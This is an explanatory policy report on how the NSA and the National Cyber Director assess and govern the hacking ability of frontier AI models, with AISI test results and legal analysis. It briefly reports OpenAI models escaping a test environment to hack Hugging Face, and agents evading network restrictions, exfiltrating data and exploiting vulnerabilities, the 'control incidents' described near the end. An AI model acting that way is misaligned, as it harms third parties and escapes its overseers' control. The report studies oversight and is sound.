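# The National Security Agency and the National Cyber Director in US decisions about the cyber risk of frontier AI

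## The agencies, the models and the events of spring 2026

The US government examines some AI models for hacking ability before their developers release them. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, provides for these examinations and lets developers decline them. Two offices are central to the decisions. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, tests models in secret and determines which are capable enough to need special handling. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, coordinates the government's cyber policy but commands no agency. Much of the work is classified, so outsiders know about it from a few published documents, officials' public statements and unnamed people who talked to reporters. These sources are not equally reliable.

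### Models, flaws and exploits

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, sees skill at cyberattack as largely a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A company that improves a model's programming will therefore probably also improve its ability to attack software, even without intending to.

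Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the inner workings of their frontier models private, sell access, and add safeguards that make the models refuse to help with attacks. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers that training produces) and run it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warns in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that users can easily strip the restrictions from open-weight models, and that the restrictions on closed models sometimes fail too. Open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber skill. In 2025 AISI put the lag at 6 to 10 months, and its later tests found a narrower gap, but the institute declined to predict whether open models would match the jumps of spring 2026 as quickly.

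A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker misuse software. An exploit is the code or technique that takes advantage of it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no repair (a "patch") exists and even users who install every update remain exposed.

Attackers and defenders can use the same model because their work starts the same way. Both read the code, look for flaws, and check that any flaw they find is real, often by writing an exploit and testing it. The attacker then breaks in, while the maintainer writes a patch. The defender's remaining work is usually slower, since a patch protects only the machines whose owners install it. CSIS's analysts expect a dangerous transition in which attackers move faster than defenders can under their older procedures. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in September that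 defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, The Record).

### Who does what in Washington

The NSA is part of the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. It collects foreign signals intelligence, which includes breaking into other countries' systems, and it protects America's classified and military networks. Its director answers to the Secretary of War, while the Director of National Intelligence oversees the NSA along with the other intelligence agencies.

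The National Cyber Director answers to the president and leads the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD). Congress created the post in 2021 to coordinate cyber policy across the executive branch, and Sean Cairncross has held it since August 2025, with a budgeted staff of 85 (Frazier, 2026, *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*).

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals. The Commerce Department's civilian centre for testing AI models, CAISI, is part of the standards institute NIST. CAISI was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until autumn 2026.

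The Treasury is on this list because banks are both critical infrastructure and an obvious target, and because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed the administration to take the new models seriously. The June order assigned the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to work together on the secret tests and the voluntary review, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

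### Anthropic holds back a model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes this decision to the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws better than "all but the most skilled humans". Over a few weeks Anthropic had used it to identify thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

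Anthropic described three of the finds in detail. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used in many firewalls. It let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. The third involved several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers. The model chained them together so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine.

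Anthropic had a motive to make its own product sound impressive, but these three claims could be checked because the maintainers had already patched the flaws. For many of the unpatched flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let anyone confirm later that the company had the details in April. The independent software developer Simon Willison (2026) sided with Anthropic the same day in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

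Eleven outside organisations received the model as launch partners. Six were big technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services and the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom) and three sell networking or security products (Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco). The other two were the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It wanted the people who maintain the most widely used software to start repairs before other AI developers caught up. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and the company was adding about 150 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October Anthropic moved to a standing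 programme with three tiers of access, for which security professionals can apply.

The NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre had the model in April, while the White House was still negotiating over it, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* newsletter reported. CISA did not have it, so the agency responsible for protecting civilian networks could not use a model that was finding flaws in the software those networks run on.

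Officials had several reasons to react. Anthropic had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with them, and had warned publicly that such abilities would soon spread to people less committed to using them safely. Bessent was particularly worried about critical infrastructure and the financial system, according to Politico reporting cited by Frazier. CSIS's analysts also repeat a report that Mythos later proved able to breach the government's most sensitive classified systems within hours, but this should carry much less weight than the flaws with published patches.

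The concern for banks was that they use the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else, so a flaw in one of those affects many banks at once. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners. Other banks faced the same flaws but, judging by Anthropic's published list, lacked the same means of looking for them. The concern later spread beyond America. Martin counts the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors global finance for the G20 countries, among those who voiced it.

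### How fast the capability moved

The best public measurements come from AISI. They are useful for understanding the American debate because the NSA's own results are secret.

AISI tested Mythos Preview in April. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's hardest "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025. These exercises test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion takes many in sequence, so AISI had also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber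 capabilities* reports these figures and acknowledges that the network was an easy target, with no active defenders, no defensive tooling and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but could not say for sure how it would do against well-defended ones.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones that same spring, after Anthropic's. AISI also tracks the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the spring models then exceeded the projection, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

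In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the top of its internal scale. OpenAI rates a model Critical if, without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened real-world systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. OpenAI delayed Astra, and days later offered vetted defenders a version of an older model that refused fewer of their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI was following Anthropic in holding back its strongest model and serving defenders first.

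Irregular, an outside testing firm, then tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware instead of a simulation. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate on the hard challenges, up from 17% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

AISI, meanwhile, had spent five months building Zero Energy, a test network meant to last. It imitates the IT system of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, it contains no route that its builders deliberately left open. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which AISI published on 1 December, reports that both models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded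 in 11 before an unrelated technical fault cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, failed every time.

GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run, which cost $50.

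The first of three limits on what follows from this is that AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The technical report *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in its abstract that the results therefore do not describe the models as the public gets them. Testing without safeguards is arguably right for a government deciding how dangerous a model could be in the wrong hands, since safeguards can fail and a thief who stole the model could remove them. But the results are a poor guide for a company that wants to know what a stranger with an ordinary subscription can do to it today.

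Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders and responding, so the runs cannot show whether the models would have escaped notice. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking in, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The test is therefore much better evidence about taking over a network from inside than about getting in from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

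The network was also smaller than most corporate ones, with no cloud systems and no real users. An intruder has less to search in such a network, but also fewer ways in. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems right about capability, because the models did original security research and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

### Was the alarm premature?

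Frazier, writing at the start of June, notes that some cyber experts had dismissed the panic over Mythos and GPT-5.5 as premature and unjustified, though he does not name them or give their reasons. Their position was defensible at the time. The best independent evidence showed a model that beat an undefended practice network less than a third of the time, and AISI would not say that Mythos could beat a well-defended one.

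It now looks like a poor judgement of what the models could do, or soon would do. Within eight months of the Mythos announcement, two models had beaten a hardened network in every completed run the first time AISI used that network. The test had no security team, so the doubters still have some grounds for doubt, but far weaker ones than in April. The NCSC responded to the December result with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

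For a while, the sceptical view was the better forecast of damage. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, but in September Martin reported no comparable rise in attacks. In early November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that British officials were warning of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents to come, though experts had still not observed a matching increase in exploitation. But three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*.

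Those attacks differed from the ones Mythos had made people fear. None exploited a new kind of weakness, and the NCSC attributed the growth largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. AI was making familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. If that account is right, holding back the strongest models gives defenders more time to deal with the zero-day problem but does little about the attacks that organisations were reporting in November.

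## What the National Cyber Director can and cannot do

Delaying a model's release helps only if someone uses the extra time to repair systems, and in the federal government that work is divided among several agencies that do not answer to one another. The National Cyber Director is supposed to get them to follow one plan. Congress gave the Director many duties but very little power to make anyone comply, which becomes a problem when two agencies disagree about how dangerous a model is.

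### Why Congress created the post

President George W. Bush put one White House official, the cybersecurity coordinator, in charge of cyber initiatives, and President Obama kept the arrangement. The job had no basis in law, and in 2018 John Bolton, then President Trump's national security adviser, abolished it.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel set up to advise on national cyber policy, proposed in 2020 that Congress create a replacement post by statute. Its commissioners argued in testimony posted by the House Oversight Democrats that the new Director should "centralize and coordinate the cybersecurity mission at the national level". Jim Langevin, the Rhode Island Democrat who championed the post, wanted a Director with "policy and budgetary authority to reach across government", according to Frazier. Congress included the post in the annual defence bill, which became law on 1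 January 2021.

The Washington Times (2021) quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of a Washington policy group, calling Bolton's decision "frankly dumb" and the new post "a huge overreaction" to it. He said the Biden team had asked Congress not to create a Director because the team planned to appoint a deputy national security adviser for cyber. The team made that appointment anyway, so the White House had two senior cyber officials.

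He had a point about the duplication. But a president can abolish a deputy adviser's post as easily as Bolton abolished the coordinator's, and the statute protects the director's post from that. Trump, whose first administration abolished the coordinator's post, chose Sean Cairncross as director in early 2025.

### The terms of the statute

Section 1500 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code sets out the National Cyber Director's role. The president appoints the Director with the Senate's consent and can dismiss him at will. All of the Director's duties are subject to the president's "authority, direction, and control".

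The Director's first duty is to serve as the president's principal adviser on coordinating cybersecurity policy and strategy, including the adoption of emerging technology that may "enhance, augment, or degrade" the country's defences. That phrase plainly covers AI, though Congress did not mention it.

The Director also leads coordination of national cyber strategy. He monitors how well agencies carry it out and whether the results justify the cost, and he can recommend changes to their organisation, staffing and policies. His strongest tool seems to be his review of their annual budget proposals, but it is much weaker than what Langevin described. He tells the head of the agency whether a proposal is consistent with the strategy. The agency head is free to disagree, and the section does not give the Director the power to block or rewrite a budget.

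The Director leads the preparation of joint response plans for major cyberattacks and makes sure agencies rehearse them. The president must approve the operational priorities in those plans. The Director also reports to Congress every year on threats, including those from new technologies.

The list headed "Powers of the Director" mostly covers running an office. The Director may hire staff, sign contracts and adopt an official seal. He may borrow people from other agencies, including intelligence agencies, for up to three years if both sides agree, and may use other agencies' facilities "with their consent". He may issue regulations, but only to carry out his own functions. Since those functions are advising and coordinating, it is hard to see how he could use regulations to bind an AI company or another department.

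The section ends by listing what Congress did not authorise. The Director has no power to "interfere with or to direct" a military operation, a criminal or national security investigation, diplomatic activity, or an intelligence "activity, resource, or operation". He may not change the classification of intelligence information, and all agency heads keep their existing authority.

These clauses matter for frontier AI because the NSA does the secret testing. The clause on agency heads protects the NSA's defensive work as well, so the Director would gain little by successfully arguing that testing an American company's model is defensive work and not an intelligence activity.

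The president can still lend the Director some of his own authority. The clauses restrict how this statute may be interpreted, and its list of duties includes any other functions "the President may direct". DeBacker (2021), in *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight*, concluded that the lack of independent legal authority gives a president broad latitude to define the job.

### Staff and budget

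In his budget request for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, Trump proposed keeping the office at 85 full-time employees and cutting its funding by about $3 million, according to Frazier's June 2026 article. According to a budget analysis on longform.social, this would leave the office with $17 million, a cut of 18%, although the rounded figures give a cut closer to 15%. The statute lets the Director hire up to 75 people outside the usual federal rules on employment and pay, which should help him recruit specialists.

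An office of that size can organise pilot projects but would struggle to run its own model tests. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) reports that by October the office had one pilot with the Defense Department and CISA on defence infrastructure and another for rural hospitals. Cairncross had said in March that the approach was to work with states and companies to try out new security technology, lower its cost, and expand whatever succeeds.

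### The strategy and the missing AI framework

The White House released *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* on 6 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026) lists its six priorities:

- shaping adversaries' behaviour
- streamlining cyber regulations
- modernising federal networks
- securing critical infrastructure
- promoting innovation in technology and AI
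- growing the cyber workforce

All six mirror earlier government policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026). *White House Announces The 2026 Cyber Strategy For America* (2026), from the consultancy Forrester, counts five pages of actual text, the least in any US cyber strategy of the past decade, and finds little in them about how anyone would carry out the plans. On implementation, the White House said the priorities would guide action and spending through "follow-on policy vehicles", as quoted in Cyber Daily's *Trump releases US National Cyber Strategy* (2026).

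Leaving the details to later documents would be reasonable if those documents arrived. But a strategy with little detail is a particular problem for this office, because the Director reviews agencies' budgets against it. Almost any spending plan is consistent with promoting AI innovation, so the Director has little basis for challenging an agency's budget.

One candidate for a follow-on document was already in progress. In February, Cairncross told a technology industry conference that his office was writing an AI security policy framework "hand-in-glove" with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Washington Technology's *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework*. He said the internet's builders had optimised it for commerce and ease of use, and engineers had been adding security ever since. He wanted AI to have security from the start.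 He gave no completion date, and the White House does not appear to have published the framework.

*White House Unveils AI Security Strategy Covering Frontier Models And Critical Infra* (2026), an article on Yellow.com, describes a national AI security strategy released on a Monday in June, the week after Executive Order 14409, which would be 8 June. The article relies on a summary credited to another outlet, Industrial Cyber, and no White House document of that name and date has come to light. The most likely explanation is that the article garbles one or both of the related documents Trump issued the week before: the order itself on 2 June and a memorandum on AI in national security agencies on 5 June. Its three topics (frontier models, cyber defence and critical infrastructure) fit the order fairly well. The article does not prove that the February framework was finished.

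In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It comes from the June order and is separate from the framework Cairncross announced in February.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of War and the NSA Director 120 days, until 3 October, to write a joint strategy for managing AI risk, with baseline security practices for national security agencies. The National Cyber Director is one of four officials who review the strategy before publication, and he also reviews the standard methods the NSA and the intelligence agencies are to use for testing AI. The memorandum has no procedure for a reviewer who objects. Cairncross's office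 was drafting AI security policy in February, but by June its assigned role, at least for the national security agencies, was to comment on other people's drafts.

### Cairncross's case against rules

Cairncross wanted developers to build security into AI early, but without government rules requiring it. He saw no conflict between these aims because he thought security would help American companies sell their technology. In March he called security "a fundamental piece of the ability to scale" AI and argued that countries buying cheaper Chinese technology would suffer for it later, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

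Cairncross argued against a regulatory regime on 4 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. He said it would "strangle growth, development, and innovation" and be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials had finished adopting it (CyberScoop, *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI*, 2026). He proposed a flexible structure for sharing information between industry and government, which could adapt after a breach. The timing was awkward because OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

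Technical rules in this field would age fast, though forty-eight hours is an exaggeration. AISI's tests suggest that models' cyber skills are improving quickly, so a law that fixed a particular test score might be useless within a year. A law could instead require developers to submit their strongest models for testing and leave an agency to keep the test up to date. Executive Order 14409 already works much like that, except that developers may decline. Rapid progress is therefore a good reason to keep technical details out of legislation, but it has little bearing on whether testing should be voluntary.

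On 1 October Cairncross made a different and better argument. He said that once the government enters a field directly, it tends to want to "adjust the dials directly", and that the change is hard to reverse. Because this is a claim about how officials behave, it would apply even to a well-written rule. If he is right, it also strengthens his first argument, because rules that quickly become outdated do more harm when they are hard to remove. However, Starks's account of the speech includes no example of this tendency.

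Cairncross was less relaxed about the threat than about regulation. He told a conference in September that America and its allies were "buying time" for their systems to become more secure, and that a country that fell behind would find it hard to catch up. He also said that, in finding flaws and writing code, AI had "dragged to the surface" problems that organisations had neglected for decades, rather than creating a new set. Starks (2026), in *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*, reports both remarks. The age of the flaws that Mythos found and the familiar methods in the autumn's attacks mostly support this second remark, but the Hugging Face incident fits it less well because the models were the intruders. By the end of September, Cairncross was urging chief executives to monitor the AI agents working in critical infrastructure,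 according to Starks (2026), in *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*.

### When two agencies disagree about a model

Suppose a developer brings a new model to the government. The NSA runs its classified tests and finds the model below the threshold for a "covered frontier model", the category that triggers special handling. CISA disagrees. Its analysts accept that the model does poorly against hardened networks, but they think it would do very well against the weakly defended ones that small hospitals and water utilities run. (This case is invented.)

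Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the NSA Director makes the determination "in consultation with" the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others. The National Cyber Director is therefore entitled to be heard but does not make the decision. The order does not define consultation, so a short phone call might satisfy the requirement.

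The Director can invite both agencies to a meeting and ask the NSA to explain its result. If the NSA agrees, he can borrow one of its specialists to help his staff understand the tests. He can recommend that the benchmark include weakly defended networks. His position is a little stronger on the benchmark's design, because the agencies that design it must consult the White House Chief of Staff "through the National Cyber Director", so he speaks for the Chief of Staff as well as for himself.

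If none of that works, he can take the dispute to the president. He can also raise the general problem in his annual report to Congress, though he cannot declassify the NSA's results to support his case. At budget time he can tell either agency that its spending plans do not fit the national strategy.

The National Cyber Director cannot make the NSA change its finding or repeat the test. He cannot make CISA drop its objection or issue an emergency directive, because the power to issue those directives belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, and the order requires only that the department consult him. He cannot make the developer wait either, because the order does not require new models to be licensed. If the NSA Director listens to everyone and keeps the original finding, it stands unless the president or the Secretary of War intervenes.

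CISA could still warn hospitals and utilities on its own authority. Helping CISA do this might do more good than the Director winning the argument over the threshold.

### Would more powers help?

Costello and Montgomery, who were both closely involved in the Solarium Commission's work, saw this weakness within weeks of the law's passage. In *How the National Cyber Director Position Is Going to Work* (2021), they wrote that the law gave the Director functions and responsibilities but "few authorities independent of those already vested in the president" (quoted in Frazier). They expected the Director's effectiveness to depend on being close to the president and having the president's confidence.

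John Costello then joined the Office of the National Cyber Director as chief of staff to the first Director, Chris Inglis, according to ExecutiveGov's *John Costello Joins National Cyber Director Office as Chief of Staff*. Four years later, Costello and Mark Montgomery were still discussing how an administration might "clarify and reinforce" the Director's role, this time with Inglis, at an event described in FDD's *Coaching the Cyber Team* (2025).

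The statute and the documents of June 2026 support the first half of that argument. Executive Order 14409 names the National Cyber Director five times. Each time, another official makes the decision or leads the work, and the Director's role is to be consulted or to coordinate.

The second half is harder to test. Geller (2026) reports in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* that Cairncross, once a close ally of the president, lost favour as he clashed with other officials over AI security and is now leaving the government. Costello and Montgomery would have predicted roughly this. But Bessent was already driving AI policy in the spring, reportedly because he thought Cairncross was moving too slowly. If Cairncross still had the president's confidence then, it was not enough to prevent this. Bessent ran a department and wanted quick action, while Cairncross had a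 small office and doubts about government intervention, so we cannot tell from this single case how much the limits of the office contributed to the outcome.

Frazier at least partly blames the design of the office, and he would model it on the US Trade Representative's. The State Department led trade negotiations through the 1950s. Congress thought foreign policy had too much influence on trade, so in 1962 it created a special representative inside the Executive Office of the President. Later changes added money and legal authority, and by the end of the 1970s the representative had "primary responsibility" for developing trade policy and coordinating its implementation.

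Frazier would give the National Cyber Director the same "primary responsibility" within the Executive Office for cyber strategy, along with "lead responsibility" for planning and carrying out the response to emerging cyber risks. He would let the office keep agencies' regulations from conflicting and give it more say over cyber spending across the government. Separately, he wants the president to pay for more technical experts. Cairncross told the Senate that he had no technical background in cyber.

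The comparison with the trade representative is imperfect because negotiating trade with foreign governments is a distinct job, which Congress could transfer entirely from the State Department. Cyber work is spread among agencies that run their own networks, investigations and intelligence operations, and Congress could not move all of it into a small White House office.

Frazier's wording also limits the change's effect. Primary responsibility "within the Executive Office of the President" would help the Director in a dispute with the science office or the National Security Council staff, but not with the Treasury or the NSA, which are outside the Executive Office. Lead responsibility for the government's response would be broader, but would conflict with the clauses that protect agency heads and intelligence work. Unless Congress also changed those clauses, the NSA Director would still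 decide the hypothetical case above.

Giving the Director more authority over spending seems the most promising of the legal changes, because agencies would have a reason to listen to the Director before a dispute arose. But a Director who opposed new rules would be unlikely to use stronger powers to write them, and the president could still dismiss any Director at will.

Nicholas Leiserson, who worked on the original legislation and later served in the office, puts more weight on habit. He told CyberScoop, in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross faces challenges on policy, bureaucracy, threats*, that a new organisation has to "build up the muscle memory" of how it fits in with the other agencies. The history of the trade representative's office gives his view some support, since it took more than a decade to reach its full standing.

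Hiring more experts would not require Congress to rewrite the statute, and it would help with the disputed model. The order already entitles the Director to be consulted about the NSA's finding, but he needs people who can follow the tests well enough to spot a mistake. The 2027 budget request would leave him with the same number of staff and less money.

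## What the NSA may do, and how it tests models

The NSA has the staff and technical skill that the National Cyber Director's office lacks. Tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors work at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to probe top models for dangerous abilities. That slightly understates the role of CAISI, which also tests frontier models, though the NSA knows more about breaking into computers. The NSA has little legal power over the companies that build the models.

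### Two missions, and no power to regulate

The NSA collects foreign signals intelligence under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and which still sets the basic rules for American intelligence agencies. Signals intelligence is information taken from other people's communications and electronic systems, such as an intercepted phone call or files copied from a foreign ministry's server. According to an older NSA mission statement, the agency also "enables computer network operations", which include hacking.

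The agency's other mission is to protect national security systems, which it defines as networks that contain classified information or are otherwise critical to military and intelligence activities. Bank networks are not national security systems, and AI companies' networks ordinarily aren't either. The NSA Director is the "National Manager" for national security systems, a role that dates to a 1990 presidential directive, and can set security requirements for the agencies that run them. The NSA also produces and distributes the keys and codes that the government uses to secure its weapons.

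Neither of the NSA's missions allows it to license an AI model, fine a private developer or order one to hand over an unreleased system. Executive Order 14409 did not give it these powers. The order lets the NSA Director designate models but explicitly rules out a mandatory licensing or approval process, as Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* notes.

The government has leverage as a customer. Under the White House memorandum of 5 June, the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no supplier should be able to disable or materially change a system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year, including for testing, so an agency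 could keep testing a model from a company it had otherwise stopped buying from. Losing these contracts could hurt a large developer, but the threat means little to one that sells nothing to the military or the intelligence agencies.

VandeHei writes that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, "like a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He does not name the models or his sources. If he is right, the developers gave way for reasons other than a legal duty to the NSA. They may have agreed with the agency, or wanted to stay on good terms with a government that buys from them.

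### From protecting AI to testing it

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the agency's AI Security Center in September 2023. He put it inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the part of the NSA that works with private industry, according to Quartz's *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023). The centre took over the agency's scattered work on AI security and was to develop good practice, evaluation methods and risk frameworks so that national security agencies and defence contractors could adopt AI safely, as the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* explains. At that stage, enemy attacks on the government's AI were a much bigger concern than the damage commercial models might do to other computers.

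The Biden White House (2024) expanded this work in a national security memorandum that October. The memorandum gave the NSA 120 days to build, through the centre, a capability for "rapid systematic classified testing" of models' ability to "detect, generate, and/or exacerbate offensive cyber threats". The tests were to assess how far misuse of a model could accelerate offensive cyber operations.

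That is hard to measure because, read strictly, it requires comparing attackers who have the model with attackers who do not. AISI's success rates on practice networks provide only part of that comparison, since a model that completes an attack in 15 hours is a huge help to an amateur but perhaps a modest one to a foreign intelligence service. The NSA studies those services, so it is well placed to judge the difference.

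The memorandum said little about how the NSA should run these tests, but it was more specific about the Energy Department's tests for nuclear and radiological risk. The department had to finish its first evaluation within 30 days of getting a model at a suitable classification level. It had to test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training or other changes that might improve their performance. The NSA may well test modified models too, since a thief or a hostile government could modify a stolen one, but the memorandum did not require it.

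The NSA had a specialist role in this scheme, which civilians ran. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute (later renamed CAISI, and separate from Britain's AISI) was the developers' main point of contact and led the unclassified testing. Other agencies had to share their results with it within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. If any agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute was to tell the developer. All testing required the developers' agreement.

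Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum and the guidance issued under it. In it, Trump complains that earlier administrations' "undue bureaucracy" slowed the adoption of AI. The NSA keeps its role in testing commercial models for hacking ability, now under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June and which provides for classified benchmarks.

Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, each wrote half of *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, and they disagree about how much the memorandum changed. Nguyen argues that the Biden administration routed frontier model testing through NIST, a civilian body, and that Trump's memorandum brings it in-house. Horowitz finds more continuity than change in what the Biden and Trump documents require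 of national security agencies.

Horowitz seems more accurate, at least on testing. Nguyen's contrast partly compares two different kinds of test. NIST's institute was examining whether a model might endanger the public, while the June memorandum mainly concerns whether a system is reliable and secure enough for the government's own use. The Biden memorandum had already left the second kind of test to the agencies that wanted to use the systems, and had given the NSA the classified cyber work. But Nguyen is right about the direction of change. The June memorandum does not mention NIST, and the Secretary of Commerce is not among the fifteen officials to whom Trump addressed it.

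The same memorandum gave the NSA new jobs. It told the agency to help draw up a plan for more computing power, including high-security AI facilities and a test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money. It also told the NSA to set up exchanges for agencies to share data and models across classified networks.

The NSA must also work with the Departments of War and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The help may include threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, staff vetting and better security for data centres. One named threat is malicious distillation, in which a rival copies some of a stronger model's abilities by training its own model on that model's answers.

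### A new name and some public advice

The NSA's AI Security Center is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. Its public page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, uses "super intelligence" where most people would write "AI", and credits the agency with decades of expertise in it. The new name therefore does not mean that the NSA has machines more intelligent than people. The centre's stated purpose is still to promote secure AI in national security systems and the defence industry. It defines its field as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing".

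Those three verbs cover different problems. A model learns the wrong thing if an attacker tampers with its training data, and it reveals the wrong thing if a user tricks it into giving up a secret. Of the three, "doing" the wrong thing is the hardest to separate from the dangers that worried officials in Washington in the spring, but the page does not mention testing commercial models before their release.

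In May 2025 the centre issued advice on securing the data that organisations use to train and run AI, according to the NSA. In December the agency joined CISA and Australia's cyber security centre in advising on AI in operational technology, the equipment that runs factories, pipelines and power stations.

By October 2026 the NSA was addressing AI systems that misbehave during testing. Its guidance with CAISI, CISA and others (NSA, 2026) sets out ten practices for handling "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant real-world actions that its user did not intend. Examples include agents that get round network restrictions, move sensitive data out, or find and exploit a vulnerability to gain access. OpenAI's models had done something very similar to Hugging Face three months earlier. The guidance is voluntary and covers preparing for, detecting, containing and reporting such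 incidents.

### What "access to all the models" means

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an intelligence conference in Bethesda, Maryland, on 27 August, "We want access to all the models," and said the agency would use that access. He said it was having many conversations with industry, especially the frontier companies. According to Defense One, he did not name the companies or say which models the NSA was using or whether anyone had given it an unreleased one.

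Defense One lists three things that "access" could mean. The NSA might use a model through a service that the developer controls, run a copy inside a government facility, or receive a model to test the security of classified networks. If the model stays on the developer's computers, the developer could in principle see what the NSA asks the model to do, which would expose a classified test. Running a copy on the NSA's own machines avoids that, but the developer must then trust the government to guard the model, its most valuable property, and the government must have enough chips to run it.

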